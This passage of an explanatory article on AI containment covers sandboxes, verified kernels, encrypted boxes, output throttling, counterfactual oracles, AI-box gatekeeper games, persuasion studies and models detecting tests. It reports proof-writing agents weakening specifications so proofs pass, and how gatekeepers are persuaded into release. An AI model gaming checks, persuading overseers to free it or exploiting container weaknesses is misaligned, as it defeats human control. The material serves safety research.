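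For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched public databases and found critical vulnerabilities from the previous two years in every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they checked. They recommended adapting existing tools rather than writing new ones, and combining different kinds of tools, because tools of the same kind tend to have the same limitations.

They also expected trouble with the hardware that AI needs. Large systems run on many computers, so each computer needs its own trusted program to enforce the rules. Most of the computation happens on graphics processors, whose driver software is complicated and needs deep access to the machine. Many current products avoid this difficulty by running the model on the developer's servers and putting only the code that the model writes into the container. Such a container is much easier to build and protects the user's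 files and network, but it gives no assurance about the servers that hold the model.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

Stronger barriers usually place a greater burden on developers, who will not use a container if that burden is too great. Babcock and his co-authors therefore sorted containment measures by how much they burden developers. The table combines the definitions in their 2016 paper with the examples they added in 2017.

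| Class | Cost to developers | Examples | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | About that of adopting a software library | Virtual machines, firewalls, sandboxes | Teams that do not expect to build a human-level system |
| Medium | Noticeable loss of speed or convenience | Imitating each instruction in software, specialised hardware, extra live supervision tested with drills | Teams that know their system may reach human level |
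| Heavy | Severe loss of speed, convenience or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers, computing on encrypted data, a data centre in a very inaccessible place | Superintelligence |

Earlier writers had concentrated on heavy containment, reasonably arguing that nothing less could hold a superintelligence. Babcock and colleagues replied that a company in a race would fall behind if it adopted heavy measures, so it probably wouldn't. They wanted research on lighter measures that responsible teams would accept.

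A team chooses its containment based on how capable it thinks the system is, but it runs the tests to measure that capability. The 2017 guidelines solve only part of this problem. Under them, light containment only has to hold a surprisingly capable system long enough for the team to notice the breakthrough and move to stronger containment.

A measure can also move from medium to light. A barrier that costs little to run still counts as medium while it is incompatible with the tools developers prefer, and becomes light once someone fixes the incompatibility. This was one of the reasons given for starting early.

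### Present practice at Anthropic

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy designed their container for laboratory tests, but companies now also use containers for everyday work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes this use in unusual detail. The company's developers now routinely give Claude models enough access to take down an internal service. Better training has made failures less likely, but wider access increases the damage a failure could do, and containers limit that damage.

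Anthropic uses a different form of isolation for each of three products. In its chat service, claude.ai, the code Claude writes runs in a temporary container on the company's servers. The files last for one session, and the code cannot reach the user's computer. This makes serious damage unlikely, but it also means Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot work on the user's own files.

Claude Code runs on a programmer's own machine and would be of little use there without access to files and tools. An operating-system sandbox lets it read files, write only inside the current workspace, and use the network only with permission. Before Anthropic added the sandbox, Claude Code asked for approval before writing a file, running a command or using the network, and users who saw many requests paid less attention to each. The sandbox reduced these requests by 84 per cent, because the agent can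 act freely inside the boundary. This figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented, but it does show that a barrier can save its users work, which Babcock's cost classes do not allow for.

The third product, Claude Cowork, is for general office work, and its users often cannot judge whether a technical command is safe. It therefore runs code in a full virtual machine on the user's desktop. The virtual machine can reach only Claude's settings folder and a folder the user selects, and login credentials are kept outside the virtual machine. Users can also make a folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. Anthropic's rule is to match the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to supervise.

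In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no component outside it could authorize an exception. As a result, the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main control program out of the virtual machine but kept the code executed by the agent inside, and judged that this reduced security only slightly.

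Across all three products, the mature, widely used parts held up, and the weaknesses appeared in what Anthropic had built around them. In the most consequential incident, an outbound filter that Anthropic had written failed. This pattern supports the 2017 advice to adapt existing tools. Anthropic now treats each entry on a list of approved addresses as permission for everything a program can do at that address.

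Companies that installed Cowork also found that the isolation kept their security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic provides event logs as a remedy, but administrators retrieve these afterwards and cannot use them for live monitoring. A container can therefore help meet the first of the six requirements while making the second, trustworthy records, harder to meet.

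Anthropic trusts mature components because they have withstood years of attacks by people, but AI systems may search for flaws faster. In his September 2026 post *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security expert Bruce Schneier endorsed a tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern AI agent with strong hacking skills. This makes ruling out whole classes of flaw in advance more attractive than repairing flaws one at a time.

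### Proving that the container is correct

In formal verification, engineers specify precisely what a program should do in every situation, then construct a mathematical proof that the code always meets that specification. A proof-checking program confirms each step. The proof covers every case the specification describes, whereas testing can only sample the program's behaviour.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which leaves file systems, device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs outside the kernel. It has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, about a thousandth the size of a conventional kernel. According to Heiser, the original proof took 200,000 lines to verify 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof for each line of code. The proof took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools. The team finished it on 29 July 2009, and the proofs have since grown to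 well over a million lines. Because the effort rises with the square of the specification's size, a kernel with a specification ten times as long would take roughly a hundred times the work.

The most useful proofs for containment concern isolation. A program on seL4 can reach a piece of memory or another program only if it holds an access token for it. Two programs without a shared channel should therefore be unable to affect each other, even if one contains a complete virtual machine. Researchers have proved that the kernel follows its specification and can enforce confidentiality and integrity. On some processors, they have also proved that the compiled kernel matches its C code, so users need not trust the compiler.

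seL4's guarantee holds only under stated assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proofs assume are correct. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as described, and that devices able to write directly to memory are absent or well behaved. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, which carry information in how long operations take. Sison (2026) describes work to prove that seL4 can close those channels.

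A 2026 audit showed why it matters which code a proof covers. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, release 17.0.0 mainly fixed problems in unverified versions of the kernel and in code that the proofs do not cover, and Anthropic had reported a number of these problems. The auditors knew from the proofs where flaws could still be, which is a large advantage over searching millions of lines of code.

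In March 2026 Heiser reported that seL4's verification applied only to machines using a single processor core. A large AI model runs on thousands of cores and on graphics processors that access memory directly, so seL4 cannot yet provide a verified container for the model itself. Containing the code that a model writes is a more realistic use.

### What AI-written proofs change

Verification has remained rare because writing proofs takes so much labour, but AI is quickly reducing that labour. In February 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that a model small enough for organisations to run on their own computers proved 51.67 per cent of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27.06 per cent. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, from the same year, reached 77.6 per cent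 by combining a model with conventional proof tools. The three results use different selections of theorems, so they are better evidence of improvement than of its exact size.

By autumn, AI agents were completing whole projects. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system, in 102 days. Agents wrote most of the 1.6-million-line proof for the 6,657-line kernel, roughly 240 lines of proof for each line of code. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and two in the hardware model and its translation. Unlike the seL4 proofs that Heiser describes, the proof covers several processor cores running at once. When the researchers changed the kernel, an agent repaired the proofs within hours. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, directed agents for five weeks to produce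 a verified chain from application code down to a processor design.

The xv6 result is directly relevant to containers because the system includes a sandbox. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that an arbitrary, unverified program inside it cannot corrupt the kernel or change any files except those it was handed already open. They did not prove that one program cannot leak information to another. The theorem therefore limits the damage a contained program can do, but does not establish the first requirement on the 2016 list, that there are no unintended channels.

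If one AI proves the safety of a container for another, people don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs whoever wrote them. They do have to trust the checker and the statement it checks, and agents have caused problems with the statement. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents sometimes weakened a specification to make the proof easier. At one stage, a theorem about crash recovery was empty because it assumed that the disk was fresh after every restart. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the project was finished.

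*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) likewise warns that agents can produce convincing evidence for incorrect software as easily as they can verify correct software. It proposes trusting no agent or solver by default and protecting the specifications from change. People then work on deciding exactly what the container must guarantee instead of writing proofs. This is a good exchange because a short specification is much easier to review than the code it describes, but people may still overlook a guarantee that the container needs.

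Making proofs easier to produce would help most with the custom parts that Anthropic found weakest. An outbound filter, for example, is much smaller than a kernel, and Heiser reports early signs that automated tools can verify components of fewer than 500 lines. If that holds for filters, verification could become practical for medium containment as well as heavy.

### Running the system on encrypted data

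A proposal from 2010 tries to make the container's physical leaks harmless. It relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* describes as a way to have someone process data without giving them access to it. If E encrypts, D decrypts and f is any computation, the scheme provides an operation Eval that works without the secret key:

D(Eval(f, E(x))) = f(x)

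Homomorphic encryption lets a computer turn encrypted data into an encrypted result without revealing either to the computer. It is normally used to keep the data private. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, proposes using it to protect the world from a program. The encrypted data consists of the AI's own code and the information it needs, and the computer runs that code in encrypted form.

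The argument for the box works by contradiction. If the encrypted AI could detectably affect its surroundings, perhaps through the computer's heat or radio emissions, an observer could tell it from an encrypted harmless program by watching the machine. But the encryption is secure only if nobody without the key can tell two encrypted messages apart. So if the encryption is secure, the AI has no detectable influence. Unlike a Faraday cage, which weakens the emissions, this scheme lets them out but ensures that they carry nothing from the AI that anyone can read.

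To get something useful out, Christiano adds an automatic test. The AI writes its answer in encrypted form, and the operators then destroy the AI. They run the test on the encrypted answer and decrypt only the one bit that shows whether it passed. If it failed, they decrypt nothing more. In the original proposal, the answer is the design of a second AI that the test certifies as friendly. The operators run that AI in encrypted form and decrypt only its output.

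Encrypting an AI's computations has severe drawbacks. Christiano called the known encryption schemes very inefficient, and Babcock and colleagues classed the method as heavy containment. The method also depends on an unproved assumption that a certain mathematical problem is hard. The secret key must be kept well away from the AI, since computations that use the key can leak it. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a later project, relies on schemes that work only on quantum computers. Operators also cannot read the system's logs or inspect its memory without using the key.

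Readers of the original post mostly criticized the test. One thought it very unlikely that people could certify an AI designed by a hostile superintelligence but not build a friendly one themselves. Christiano disagreed about the odds but accepted that the test, not the quarantine, was the weak point. He suggested that it would be safer to ask only for the solution to a problem that has one correct answer and can be checked automatically. If several answers would pass, the AI can influence the people outside by choosing among them.

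## Limits on what the system can say

Barriers around and inside the computer deliberately leave open the channel that carries the system's answers to people. An oracle is useful only because people read its answers and then act differently. Operators therefore cannot close this channel, but they can narrow it, choose which questions to ask, and be careful about who reads the answers.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses a deliberately pessimistic model of the problem. The box is perfect, and the oracle picks one output from a list. At least one output would eventually lead people to release the oracle, and release brings the highest reward available. An oracle that maximises its reward therefore picks such an output. Nobody knows whether one exists for real people. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume it does because a design that is safe in the worst case should also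 be safe in milder ones.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, gives a reason to build an oracle despite the danger of its answers. It points out that people with opposed politics or religions would want different things from an AI that acts in the world, but they would all want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. This makes the goal simpler, though an accurate answer can still do harm.

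### Counting the bits

Output throttling means limiting how much information the system can send. In a strict version, the oracle may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

A bit is the information in a choice between two options. An answer chosen from k options carries at most log₂(k) bits. A series of n such answers can take kⁿ different forms, so it carries at most n · log₂(k) bits. For example, 20 answers with three options each can take 3²⁰ forms, or about 3.5 billion, so they carry at most about 32 bits.

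| Output | Distinguishable messages | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes" or "no" | 2 | 1 |
| One "yes", "no" or "undetermined" | 3 | 1.6 |
| One probability to three decimal places | About 1,000 | 10 |
| Twenty three-way answers | About 3.5 billion | 32 |
| A page of 3,000 characters at 8 bits each | A number with more than 7,000 digits | 24,000 |

Most possible pages of text are gibberish. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that ordinary English carries only about one bit per letter. A readable page can still carry about 3,000 bits, and an oracle limited to three possible answers would have to answer almost 1,900 questions to send as much.

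The bound limits the size of a hidden message. A choice among 3.5 billion possibilities carries about 32 bits, which is enough for four characters of text but not for a working program or a moving letter. The bound holds however intelligent the oracle is, because it depends only on the number of options.

Limiting the information in each answer depends on counting every option. If the oracle can decline to answer, silence is another option, and if it controls when an answer appears, the timing carries information too. Operators can deal with both by releasing one of the permitted answers at a fixed time. They also need to limit the total number of questions, because the bits add up even when each answer is restricted. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* notes that a richer answer, such as a probability to three figures, is riskier but may save several follow-up questions.

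### What one answer can do

The bound does not measure how much one answer matters. Suppose a health ministry asks whether a new vaccine is safe. The reply carries one bit, but millions of people may take the vaccine because of it, so a false "yes" could be disastrous even without a hidden message.

Throttling does help if the operators decide in advance what they will do in response to each permitted answer. With k permitted answers, the oracle can then choose among at most k courses of action. The ministry could plan a small trial if the answer is "yes" and more laboratory work if it is "no". If both plans are acceptable, neither answer can cause a disaster through the plan. The number of permitted answers has to be small because people can review two plans, or perhaps thirty, but not 3.5 billion.

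Similarly, Armstrong and O'Rourke's "low-bandwidth oracle" must pick from a list of answers that its operators have written and believe are safe. For example, the operators might give it a list of companies and ask which one's shares will do best over the next week. Its reward would run from 1 for picking the best company to 0 for picking the worst.

The design assumes that the oracle maximizes only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination. The same problem arises if operators divide a question between oracles. Suppose they trust messages of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10. Asking two oracles for 5 bits each is safe only if the operators can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

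### Checking the answers

Some questions are hard to answer, but their answers are easy to check. Factoring a very large number may take enormous effort, while multiplying the factors to confirm the result takes almost none. Restricting an oracle to such questions removes most of the need to trust it. If a question also has only one correct answer, as Christiano suggested for his encrypted box, the oracle cannot choose among correct answers. This approach assumes that the check covers everything people care about. A test that confirms a bridge design will hold its load does not show that the design is harmless in other respects.

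When checking is possible but slow, operators can check a sample. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes asking only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, then thoroughly testing perhaps a thousand answers. Operators should draw the sample at random after the oracle has answered, so that it cannot tell which answers they will test. If all thousand are correct, operators can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of the answers are wrong. This estimates how often the oracle errs, but it could easily miss a single false answer on an important question. If there is one such answer among 100,000, a sample of a thousand has a 1 per cent chance of including it.

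Another check is to put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate and accept an answer only if they agree. A lie then works only if every oracle tells the same one. The oracles need to differ in design and must not know each other's motives, because near-copies would probably make the same choice. The method also conflicts with throttling, because false answers are more likely to match when there are fewer options. If two oracles each pick a false answer at random from k options, they match with probability 1/(k − 1). This is about 0.1 per cent with a thousand options, but 100 per cent with "yes" and "no", because there is only one false answer.

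The philosopher Toby Ord suggested resetting the oracle to its original state after each answer, so that it has no memory of earlier questions and can't adjust a long-term plan as it learns how people respond. This assumes that nothing else carries over, so operators have to keep records of past answers out of the oracle's data and hints about them out of new questions. Resetting the oracle also doesn't change what its readers remember from earlier answers.

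### Answers that nobody reads

A forecast can change the thing it forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with 26 invented companies and a small neural network that predicted their profits. When the forecast was public, a company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If a company would make 6 without a public forecast, a public forecast of 6 raises its profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. The accurate forecast is 10.5, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. Rewarding an oracle for accurate public forecasts would therefore train it to inflate this company's profit.

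In this case, only one forecast would be accurate once people heard it. According to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), there are typically several such forecasts, and the paper proposes reporting a set of values instead of picking one. The choice matters because, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains, even an oracle that only tries to be correct would get to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy people hear.

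Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is the "counterfactual oracle". Occasionally, at random, the operators hide the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the answer and rewards the oracle. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is

R = I · S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is the true value, S is the score, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. With the score −(F − o)², the expected score is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Since only hidden answers earn anything, the best answer is the value to expect if nobody reads it. In the experiment, the network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, while its error on public forecasts did not. It had learned to say 6, as intended, even though publication raised the profit to 7.8.

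The drawback is that people get a forecast for a world in which they never saw it. For warnings, this is an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that they can then prevent from coming true. The paper also describes a variant that hides answers only in the oracle's planning model, so the operators need not discard real answers.

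The counterfactual design depends on an automatic scorer that the oracle cannot influence, and on an oracle that optimizes only its current reward. Each question must also have an outcome to score against even when the answer stays hidden. For example, operators can ask whether a treatment works only if doctors are willing to test it without seeing the answer. After hiding an answer, the operators must not put the same question to a second oracle, or the first will be predicting what happens after people read the second's answer.

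These assumptions concern what the oracle is rewarded for, so the design is partly motivation selection. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) go further toward motivation selection in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They contrast their approach with trying to contain a finished superintelligence. Their training process never uses the consequences of an answer as feedback, and separate code decides whether to release each prediction. They prove that, under stated assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The approach also needs a way to turn raw text into suitable training data, which so far exists only as a set of requirements.

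### The gatekeeper and the AI-box experiments

A person still reads what a system sends through a narrow channel. If this gatekeeper can grant the system more access, the system may be able to get out by persuading them, without finding a flaw in the box. In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who were sure they could keep saying no, and he offered to test their claim.

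Yudkowsky played the AI and his opponent played the gatekeeper in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper did not release the AI by the end. He won both games, then lost two of three later games played for higher stakes.

The rules Yudkowsky published after the second game bar real-world bribes and threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly for it to win, so tricking them into it does not count. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none but has to keep talking. Neither side may reveal anything except the result unless both agree, because Yudkowsky wanted to stop sceptics from reading a transcript and deciding they would have resisted.

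Others have tried the game since, with mixed results:

- Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games. According to Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, he approached his opponents himself, set no time limit and won many of the games but not all.
- Tuxedage, in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, reports two losses, for an overall record of three wins and three losses. Each gatekeeper paid $300 to play and would have owed $750 after a defeat. Beforehand they put their chances of losing at 2 per cent and below 1 per cent. Afterwards both thought that Tuxedage would usually beat an average person.
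- The author of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* had also considered defeat impossible, and gave in after about four hours with no money at stake.
- In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

In these games, some people who could not imagine giving in to a human opponent did so within hours, which is evidence against relying on a gatekeeper's confidence. The games do not show how often gatekeepers fail. Yudkowsky's five opponents were volunteers, and even if they had been a random sample, his three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. People are also more likely to write up a surprising defeat than a dull victory, and one commenter on the lost game had won as gatekeeper without reporting it. Other commenters offered to bet $10,000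 against $1,000 that no human could persuade them.

Because of the secrecy, we can't rule out that gatekeepers gave in to publicise the danger, or because nothing real was at stake. The rules also make the gatekeeper decide alone, without the chance to sleep on it or consult a colleague that a sensible laboratory would provide. On the other hand, a person played the AI, and a real one might be more persuasive. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and Tuxedage was unsure what the games proved.

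### Persuasion in larger experiments

Evidence about persuasion by real AI systems is now much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test with real money, people gave an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to an AI, compared with 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser.

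Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a mild form of throttling. To match the debaters, they cut the AI's messages from an average of 294 words to 55 and delayed each reply by about a minute and a half. The AI then did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, but it still moved opinions by almost 10 points. Cutting four-fifths of the words reduced the effect by only about three-tenths, so a gatekeeper who reads short paragraphs is not much safer than one who reads long ones. A strict yes-or-no limit differs because it leaves no room for an argument.

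When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This gives some support to making gatekeepers wait before they act, though the study does not show how much of the effect fades in the first few days. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) adds that people comply less over repeated interactions once it becomes clear that an AI is unreliable. This helps when gatekeepers make many small decisions and get feedback on them, but hardly at all when they make a single decision to release a system.

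The participants in these experiments were giving opinions on public policy or donating small sums, not guarding anything. A trained gatekeeper with a firm rule may be harder to persuade. But the experiments rule out the reassuring idea that only a superintelligence could argue better than a skilled human.

### Approval fatigue

Gatekeepers also fail without anyone persuading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93 per cent of its permission requests and became less attentive as the requests piled up. The approval rate alone is not proof of carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

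Experienced users let the agent proceed without asking permission about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often while it was working. They had moved from approving each step to watching for problems, which works only if they understand the task well enough to notice them. A permission prompt needs only a one-bit answer, so a narrow channel does not protect against fatigue, but asking fewer and more important questions does. This is a reason to block dangerous actions outright where possible and save the gatekeeper's attention for the rest.

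### True answers that mislead

An oracle that never says anything false can still steer people by choosing which facts to mention. This is a serious objection to relying on accuracy, because a fact-checker who checks each statement separately will find nothing wrong.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had participants discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for it. Their belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points out of 100. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, the rise was only about 4.6 points, and the model remained about as good at arguing against conspiracy theories.

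But part of that reduction came from conversations in which the model, required to stick to the facts, stopped arguing for the theory. When it kept arguing, it retained 64 per cent of the original effect. That figure is more relevant to an AI determined to persuade, so the objection still holds, though in a weaker form.

Costello and colleagues also found that when a second conversation rebutted the false claims the model had made without the accuracy rule, belief fell below its starting level. An oracle's readers cannot count on this remedy, because someone must already know the truth to correct the oracle. An answer can also mislead with only true statements, which leaves no false claim to rebut. Narrow questions are a better defence, because an oracle that may only report whether a number is prime cannot mislead by choosing which facts to include.

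A second model can help the reader judge a system's answers. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions, such as whom to hire, while talking to an AI assistant. When the assistant had a hidden goal, people made the choice that served it 65.4 per cent of the time. This fell to 30.4 per cent when a second, weaker model read the conversation and privately warned the user. The warnings also made people somewhat too suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points.

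The adviser helped least with hiring, where the reduction was 19 points and could have been due to chance. It also tended to mistake honest discussion of the candidates' merits for manipulation. Choosing between candidates means weighing many true considerations against each other, so selective emphasis is hardest to tell from good advice in this kind of decision.

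## Limits on what the system can learn

An oracle that misleads people by choosing which true facts to mention has to know something about how they will react. Most other harmful plans also depend on knowledge. A system that knows little about its operators, its hardware and the outside world is less able to make such plans, so operators may restrict the information that goes into the box as well as what comes out.

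Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, add that a system's work is easier to judge if the system knows little about people. Suppose an AI designs a transport network for a new city and the experts like the plans. If the AI knows nothing about what experts find convincing, the plans probably look good because they are good. An AI with a detailed model of human judgement may have produced plans that merely look good. Similarly, an exam score is better evidence of knowledge if the student studied the subject rather than past papers.

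This advantage shrinks if the team keeps rejecting designs and adjusting the AI, because repeated rejection also favours designs that fool the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker than that of a built-in model of people. Keeping the AI ignorant of people also rules out some kinds of oversight, because operators who closely supervise its reasoning teach it what they look for.

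### What thinking cannot add

A system can know things from three sources:

1. Its initial state, which includes whatever its training left in it.
2. Its live inputs, such as questions, files, sensor readings, search results and the responses to its own actions.
3. Inference from its initial state and its inputs.

Operators can restrict the initial state and the inputs, but inference needs no channel. The case for limiting inputs therefore rests on a theorem about what inference can achieve, the data-processing inequality. Let W stand for the surroundings, K for the system's initial state, X for everything it has received since, and M for whatever it has worked out. If the surroundings can influence M only through K and X, then

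I(W; M) ≤ I(W; K, X)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula means that processing cannot add information about the surroundings beyond what the initial state and the inputs carry, however intelligent the system is.

For example, suppose someone picks a four-digit code at random, which takes about 13.3 bits to specify. If nothing in the system's initial state or inputs depends on the code, its best guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, however long it computes. If an input reveals that the code is even, the system gains one bit and its chance doubles to 1 in 5,000.

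In 2000 the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a related limit on action. Each bit that a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's disorder by at most one bit more than it could without observing it. This suggests that a box should keep the AI from getting as many bits about the outside world as it would need to carry out a harmful plan reliably.

Nobody knows how to calculate that number for a real plan, and it may be small. A plan that would work in almost any surroundings needs hardly any information about the actual ones. The inequality also does not limit what the system can learn about mathematics. Mathematical truths do not depend on the surroundings, so a system that knew nothing about the world could still discover a powerful algorithm.

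Critics of the argument object that a few bits can give a system access to much more information, as when a short password opens a long document. Its defenders reply that the password helps only if the system can then read the document, and operators can block that further input. The reply is sound, but it requires operators to control every later input as well as the first.

The bound also depends on what the inputs contain, which may be more than the designers intended. A camera installed to show the system written instructions may also pick up vibrations from nearby voices. Mutual information counts everything an ideal reasoner could extract, so a system that seems ignorant today may already hold data from which a more capable version could learn much more.

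### Stores, blinds and filters

Operators can limit what the system knows by keeping knowledge in a detachable store that the system can read but not change. For a question about heat-resistant alloys, they would attach the chemistry material and leave out the psychology. Because the store is read-only, the system can't leave notes in it for a later session, which helps if operators reset the system after each answer.

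This design requires reasoning ability to be separable from factual knowledge. A language model stores both in the same parameters, so operators cannot disconnect its knowledge of psychology. Developers do connect models to external databases, but these add to what a model already knows. Developers can also leave subjects out of the training data, mainly to reduce the model's skill in them.

Blinding means withholding chosen variables, such as who the operators are or what hardware the system runs on. Medical researchers do something similar when they hide which patients are receiving a drug, though side effects can reveal it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, illustrates the general difficulty with an AI meant to predict everything well except what is in your basement. Because most facts are linked to many others, an AI trying to predict the rest of the world accurately would probably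 build something that was not technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose.

Language models can make inferences of this kind. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and named cities. The model could then state that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions, without writing out any intermediate reasoning. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the distances, together with ordinary geography, determine the city.

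Yudkowsky allows that an imperfect blind may be good enough in practice. Blinding should work best for facts that are random and easy to change. A freshly generated password has no links to history, geography or human habits, so a system that has received nothing derived from it can only guess it. Human psychology is harder to hide because almost everything people write contains evidence about it.

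Operators can also filter live inputs by allowing only approved sources or removing details that the task doesn't need. They can delay inputs too. Day-old share prices are still useful for studying the economy but nearly useless for exploiting rapid movements in the market. A filter that blocks only hazardous information leaves the system far more useful than one that blocks almost everything. But someone has to decide in advance what is hazardous, and the system may find a use for facts that looked harmless, so a selective filter doesn't provide the guarantee that made the information-theoretic argument attractive.

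### Simulated worlds

The most ambitious method, which Chalmers considered, is to place the system in a simulated world and let it learn only about that world. Operators could watch how it behaves there before giving it any access to the real world. If the simulation is convincing, the system also has no reason to plan against people outside it, because it does not suspect they exist.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom identified a dilemma for this method. An AI needs little knowledge of us to answer technical questions, so it could work on the alloy problem in a world that shares our physics and chemistry but contains no trace of human history. Social questions, such as how to reduce unemployment in a particular country, require detailed knowledge of institutions, politics and the way people think. An AI with that much knowledge could probably work out that people had built its world, and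 why, so the disguise fails for the questions on which an AI's knowledge of people would be most dangerous.

Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them, especially when the puzzles stand for problems that people care about. For example, it is hard to specify the task of designing a transport network without describing its human passengers. The simulation may also have shortcuts or regularities that suggest a designer. Simplifying its physics reduces the computation it needs, but may make its answers wrong for our world.

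The method still offers some protection if the disguise fails. An AI needs very little information to know that an outside world exists, but a great deal to know what that world is like. An alloy-designing AI that correctly suspected a simulation would still know nothing about its operators' habits or the software around it, unless the questions it was given and the simulation supplied those details.

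Kumar and Garrabrant think that an AI trained in a computer-generated environment is much less likely to develop a model of people than one trained on human text and video. They concede it is unclear how to put such an AI to good use. Somebody has to translate what people want into a precise task that doesn't mention people, and such specifications tend to leave out things people care about.

### What present models already know

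Developers of the leading models have mostly taken the opposite approach. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the models' training data includes publicly available information from the internet, and their knowledge extends to June 2026. The data may even include Anthropic's account of how it contains Claude, which it published in May 2026. OpenAI's decision to cut its frontier models off from the internet during training limits their live inputs, but not what they learn from text collected earlier.

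Models also infer things about their immediate situation, and the best-studied example is whether they can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

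Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice without being asked, provided that it answers honestly. The scores also partly reflect writing style. Every judging model rated records from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and differences between the AIs that produced the records accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings. However, the best-scoring model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, is no longer among the most capable, and the trend across each company's models suggests that current ones would do better.

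Unprompted remarks are much rarer. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous robot-control tasks and examined their written reasoning where it was available. This reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19 per cent of cases when it answered a single prompt and in 6 per cent when it controlled a simulated robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, even though the camera images were not photorealistic.

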